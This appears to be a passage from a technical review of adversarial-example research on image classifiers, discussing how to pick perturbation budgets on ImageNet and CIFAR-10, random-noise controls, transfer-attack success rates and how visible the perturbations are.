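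An ImageNet picture should keep its label at a larger ε than a CIFAR-10 picture, because the object covers many more pixels. The extra pixels help much more against random noise than against smooth perturbations. Each pixel in a picture 32 pixels wide corresponds to a block of 49 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. If an attacker randomly adds or subtracts 16 at each pixel, the block's average typically changes by only about 2.3, and a viewer can still make out the shape. But a smooth perturbation that raises the whole block by 16 changes the average by the full 16.

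Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested people on ImageNet pictures perturbed at ε = 32. They crafted the images on ten convolutional networks, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. Thirty-eight participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the crafted images than on clean ones. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 participants did worse on the crafted images.

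Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class. Their evidence is mostly informal. They invite readers to look at the examples, and they surveyed 13 participants by email about longer viewing. They also show a cat that already looked a little like a dog and looked more like one even at ε = 8. An error on ImageNet at ε = 32 can therefore be genuine, depending on the picture and how long someone looks at it.

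### Subtracting noise

The usual control is random noise that adds +ε or −ε to each value in the image with equal probability. It uses the full budget but no information about any model. If C is the target model's error on clean images, N is its error with this noise, and A is its error under attack, then N − C is the effect of the noise and A − N is the additional effect of the crafted direction.

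*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) measures this control at ε = 16 on 5,000 ImageNet images. It also tests Perlin and Gabor noise, two kinds of computer-generated pattern that need no surrogate. The table compares its median results for Inception v3 with the transfer errors that Kurakin and colleagues measured on an Inception v3 at the same budget. Kurakin and colleagues used the ELU version of the network as the surrogate.

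| Perturbation, ε = 16 | Error on Inception v3 | Above clean error | Above random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | – | – |
| Random ±16 | 27.0% | 4.7 points | – |
| Gabor noise | 49.1% | 26.8 | 22.1 |
| Perlin noise | 57.7% | 35.4 | 30.7 |
| FGSM, transferred | 53% | about 31 | about 26 |
| I-FGSM, transferred | 47% | about 25 | about 20 |
| Iterative, least likely class, transferred | 31% | about 9 | about 4 |

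The two studies used different samples, and possibly separately trained copies of the network, so differences of a few points mean little. Even so, most of FGSM's effect clearly comes from the crafted direction. But the least-likely-class attack hardly does better than random noise when transferred, although it succeeds on its own surrogate almost every time.

The subtraction gives only a net figure, because noise can also correct a wrong label. A stricter test would keep only the images that the target labels correctly both when clean and under random noise, and report the share of those that it misclassifies under the crafted perturbation. If the attack also succeeds on every image that the target misclassifies under noise, this share is (A − N)/(1 − N), or about 36% for FGSM here.

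The control should also get the same number of attempts as the attack. With 10,000 random draws per image, at least one draw fooled Inception v3 on 46.8% of the images, while a typical single draw fooled it on 27.0%. The 46.8% figure is the right comparison for an attacker who can query the target 10,000 times, and the 27.0% figure is the right one for a transfer attacker who submits one copy.

Perlin noise caused more errors than transferred FGSM, even though it uses no gradient. Some of the damage from a transfer attack may therefore come from the texture it adds, regardless of what the surrogate and target have in common. Elsayed and colleagues used a better control for this: they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps the texture but breaks its match with the image. At ε = 32, two networks that they had not used to craft the perturbations mislabelled 83% to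 94% of the images with the original perturbation and 5% to 15% with the flipped one, depending on the network and the type of object. The figures for flipped perturbations include the networks' ordinary mistakes.

This is strong evidence that a perturbation's direction can still matter at ε = 32, but Elsayed and colleagues kept only images that fooled all ten surrogates, which probably raised the transfer rate. Flipped perturbations also can't replace a test with random ±32 noise, which may cause more or fewer errors. Measuring the error rate under random noise takes one run of the target model per image, far less computation than crafting the attack.

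Other noise tests support the same conclusion but are harder to compare. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), a random perturbation, probably at the study's ImageNet budget of ε = 10, fooled ImageNet networks 8% to 10% of the time, while the paper's attack succeeded 34% to 51% of the time. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) added Gaussian noise to 100 photos that five networks all classified correctly. The noise fooled the networks much less often than crafted images did, and it never produced a chosen target label. For one photo, they also plotted where each network's label changed, and found that it changed at a shorter distance along VGG-16's gradient than along a random direction.

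At extreme budgets, transfer rates don't measure how strong an attack is. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) tests PGD images crafted on an Inception v3 that appears to take pixel values from −1 to 1. With a budget equivalent to 16 out of 255, 17% to 18% of the images transferred to two other networks. With ε set to 16 on the network's own scale, the attack could replace the entire picture, and 100% transferred. The paper points out that such images are just noise.

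Whether a picture stays recognisable depends on the attack as well as on ε. In the white-box tests by Kurakin and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM fell slowly beyond ε = 32 and was almost zero at ε = 128. They attribute this fall to FGSM destroying the picture, which people could no longer recognise either. Iterative attacks made finer changes that left the picture intact even at higher budgets.

### How visible the change is

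Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared the appearance of images from 23 transfer attacks and plain PGD, all at ε = 16. They crafted the images on ResNet-50 and, as in their 2022 study, used only photos that four ordinary networks classified correctly. The table shows six of the attacks. The typical change is a root mean square, and it is approximate because it was converted here from the average PSNR, a standard measure of distortion. LPIPS compares two pictures using a neural network's internal responses, and a lower value means they look more alike.

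| Attack | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on ViT | Typical change per value | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 21.2% | 10.0 | 0.175 |
| MI-FGSM | 85.7% | 31.4% | 14.6 | 0.290 |
| DI (resized and padded copies) | 99.0% | 36.9% | 10.2 | 0.176 |
| DSM (surrogate retrained with soft labels) | 95.7% | 27.3% | 10.2 | 0.177 |
| RFA (adversarially trained surrogate) | 77.7% | 73.3% | 15.1 | 0.226 |
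| CDA (trained generator) | 99.2% | 82.1% | 15.7 | 0.337 |

PGD leaves much of its budget of 16 unused, while CDA changes nearly every pixel value by almost the full amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may conflict with transferability, since nearly all the transfer attacks scored worse than PGD on their five measures of stealth. The trade-off is not strict, since DI and DSM fooled DenseNet-121 far more often than PGD did, with almost no extra distortion. On ViT, though, the two most successful attacks in the table also changed the images most.

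Which attack ranks as easiest to see sometimes depends on the measure. RFA had the second-worst PSNR of all the attacks but the best score on SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure. Its changes are large but smooth, so they don't break up the outlines of objects. RFA also raised an adversarially trained network's error rate on these images from 22.2% to 62.0%, while no other attack raised it above 26.0%. Because RFA uses a defended surrogate, its images are the ones whose labels people most need to check.

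Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples to judge 3,000 pairs of altered images, made from ten photos. For each pair, the students said which image had higher visual quality or whether the two were similar. They rated images from generators such as CDA lowest. The study only compares attacks with each other, so it doesn't show how often an unsuspecting viewer would notice a given attack, or whether that viewer would still name the object correctly.

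An attacker may have to evade software as well as people. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the 24 attacks had produced an image, and it was correct 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. The test contained no clean images, so it doesn't measure detection. But the target model labelled almost all of CDA's images "harp", and an operator watching the labels would probably notice the same one suddenly appearing so often.

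### Attackers who can afford to be noticed

Some attackers do not need to hide the change. Addepalli and colleagues note that real adversaries are not limited to small budgets, and Elsayed and colleagues reject the idea that an adversarial example is imperceptible by definition. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter may not care that it looks grainy, as long as its audience can recognise it. A budget of ε = 32 may be reasonable for that attacker, but it is much less reasonable where a person inspects each image before the system acts on it.

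Someone uploading a banned picture doesn't need to hide the perturbation, but the picture must still show the banned object, because otherwise the filter is right to accept it. A comparison with random noise of the same size matters less here, since the uploader gains just as much from an error that random noise could have caused. That comparison is still essential for claiming that the surrogate and the target share a weakness. An attacker who can make visible changes could also crop, rotate or cover part of the picture, so a success rate at ε = 32 measures only one of their options.

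### Choosing 4, 8, 16 or 32

Kurakin and colleagues limited most of their experiments to ε = 16 because they judged that people would see such changes only as slight noise, if at all, and because attacks within that limit already caused many errors, enough to study. Dong and colleagues later fixed ε at 16 on ImageNet when they plotted success against the number of attack steps. Wang and colleagues still used 16 in their 2026 benchmark, as did the perspective-invariant attack the same year. Using the same limit lets researchers compare new attacks with old ones.

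RobustBench uses ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 4 on ImageNet. The smaller ImageNet budget makes more sense as a test of networks than as a limit based on human recognition. An attacker can change about 49 times as many values in an ImageNet picture, and white-box attacks at ε = 4 already succeed on a quarter to a half of the images in tests of RobustBench's defended networks. A limit based on human recognition should be higher for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, because objects in larger pictures stay recognisable under more noise.

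The assumptions about the label and noise are safest at a budget of 4, but this budget favours defended targets, because transfer attacks rarely succeed against them at that size. A budget of 16 favours attacks that need larger perturbations to succeed. It also shows the differences between attacks more clearly, except when the target is very similar to the surrogate.

PubDef, a defence designed specifically against transfer attacks, shows how much the choice of budget can matter. Its developers tested it at ε = 4. When Zhao and colleagues attacked it at ε = 16, GAPF, another generator-based attack, succeeded on 99.3% of images and plain PGD on 48.7%. PubDef therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can use ε = 16, though these results don't refute the claims made at ε = 4.

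A budget of 8 is a reasonable compromise on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues report consistent patterns in success and visibility at 8 and 16, so the larger budget may not be necessary for comparing attacks. On CIFAR-10, a strong white-box attack can change the true label of some pictures at 8, and this happens more often at 16. Addepalli and colleagues therefore judge robustness at 16 with query attacks that tend to preserve a picture's appearance. Their defended ResNet-18 kept 29.6% accuracy under those attacks and 22.1% under AutoAttack. Some of that gap may come from pictures whose true label changed, and some from AutoAttack being stronger.

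A budget of ε = 32 strongly favours the attacker. Addepalli and colleagues consider robustness at that budget of no practical relevance on CIFAR-10, because so many pictures no longer show their original class. On ImageNet, 32 can still be a fair test of an attacker who doesn't need to hide the perturbation, or of transfer to a very different model. A success rate on ImageNet at this budget should be reported with the share of altered pictures that people still label correctly and the target's error under random ±32 noise.
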